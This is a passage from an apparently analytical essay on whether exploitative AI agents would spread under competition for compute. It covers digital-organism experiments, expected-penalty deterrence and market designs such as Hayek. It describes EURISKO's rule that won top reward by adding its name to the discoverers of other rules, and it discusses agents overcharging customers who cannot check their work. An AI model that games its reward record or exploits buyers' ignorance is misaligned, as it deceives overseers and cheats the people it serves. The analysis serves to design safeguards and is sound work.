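### When exploitation pays

If the first four premises hold, traits that win compute will spread, almost by definition, but these traits need not be exploitative. Cocker spaniels, for example, have floppy ears because breeders liked them. Boudry and Friederich note that we could describe the dogs' genes as manipulating people into copying them, but that this would add nothing to the explanation. Similarly, if an agent wins compute by doing honest work cheaply, calling it manipulative would not help explain its success.

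Hendrycks argues that exploitative agents have an advantage because they have more options. An agent that will break the law when it can get away with it can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes more. Whether the extra options pay depends on the penalty. If breaking a rule brings a gain G, and the agent's owner has to pay a fine F with probability p, then rule-breaking pays on average only if

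G > p · F

If a violation gains $100 and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, a $1,000 fine is too low to deter it, because the expected cost is only $50. A $3,000 fine raises the expected cost to $150, which is more than the gain. The penalty must also reach whoever decides which agents to run. If the owner can close one company and open another, the same line of agents may keep running despite the fine.

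Digital organisms provide evidence for both sides of this argument. Tierra's parasites and cheats evolved without a designer, but Tierra's rules made exploitation easy. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, programs could steal energy from each other, but theft stayed fairly rare. Programs that did not steal could save energy from one round to the next and run faster later. In one recorded encounter, such a program interrupted a thief and overwrote it.

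That result may not carry over to compute. Theft in those experiments always wasted energy, and the researchers excluded lossless theft because it would have turned the dilemma into pure competition. Someone who takes over another person's processor can use nearly all of its capacity. Stealing compute does not have to weaken the thief, so other deterrents, such as passwords and penalties, have to make it unprofitable.

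Boudry also offers the reassurance that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. This is less reliably true of digital parasites. In the Stringmol experiments, more than half of the populations on a grid died out. Exploitation also does not require much intelligence. Szathmáry and his colleagues give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself.

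### Software economies with prices

Tierra had no property apart from protected memory, and its programs could not buy or sell. A market adds prices, which can make programs pay for what they use. Miller and Drexler explored this idea in *Comparative Ecology* (1988), which compared biological ecosystems, markets and an AI program called EURISKO to find out which kind of evolution would best produce capable software. They favoured a "direct market", in which programs themselves trade, instead of people trading on their behalf, and successful programs acquire more processing power.

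EURISKO illustrates what can go wrong without property rules. Douglas Lenat wrote it around 1980 as a collection of rules of thumb that could create and modify other rules. Each rule had a score for its worth, which rose when the rule helped make a valuable discovery. Lenat found that one new rule had quickly reached almost the highest possible score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

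This rule was a parasite on the credit record. It did no useful work and didn't need to run any other rule's code. It succeeded because EURISKO let rules edit the record that determined their reward and claim credit without giving anything up. Avida's organisms could not have done this because they had no access to the part of the system that calculated their merit.

Eric Baum designed an artificial economy called Hayek in the 1990s to prevent such exploitation. Small programs took turns working on a problem, bidding at each step for the right to act. The highest bidder paid the current owner, made its changes, and sold the right to the next bidder. The program that owned the right when the problem was solved received the reward. Programs that made money could produce new ones, while bankrupt programs disappeared. Under Hayek's rules, no program could take another's property without paying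 for it, and trading could neither create nor destroy money.

Suppose a program pays 10 units for the right to act. If its changes bring the problem closer to a solution, the next bidder might pay it 12, for a profit of 2. If they make matters worse, the next bidder might pay only 7, for a loss of 3. If it does nothing, it gets back about what it paid. A program like the self-crediting rule in EURISKO would earn nothing, because it could get money only by selling something another program would buy. Starting from random code, Hayek learned to solve block-stacking puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high.

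A program in Hayek could still sell a worthless position to a buyer that overvalued it. But the buyer then lost money, and buyers that repeatedly made such mistakes went bankrupt. The final reward also depended on solving the puzzle, which a computer could check. Customers of AI agents often cannot check the work they pay for, so some may never discover that they have overpaid. They also do not disappear from the market when they misjudge the work. Prices are therefore weaker at discouraging exploitation when buyers know less than sellers.

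Property rules also fail to protect people who have little to trade. Müller and his co-authors warn that AI systems and people depend on the same resources, and that an efficient replicator will eventually divert some that people need to survive. This could happen without theft, because a line of agents that pays full price for its processors and electricity can still outbid people who need them.
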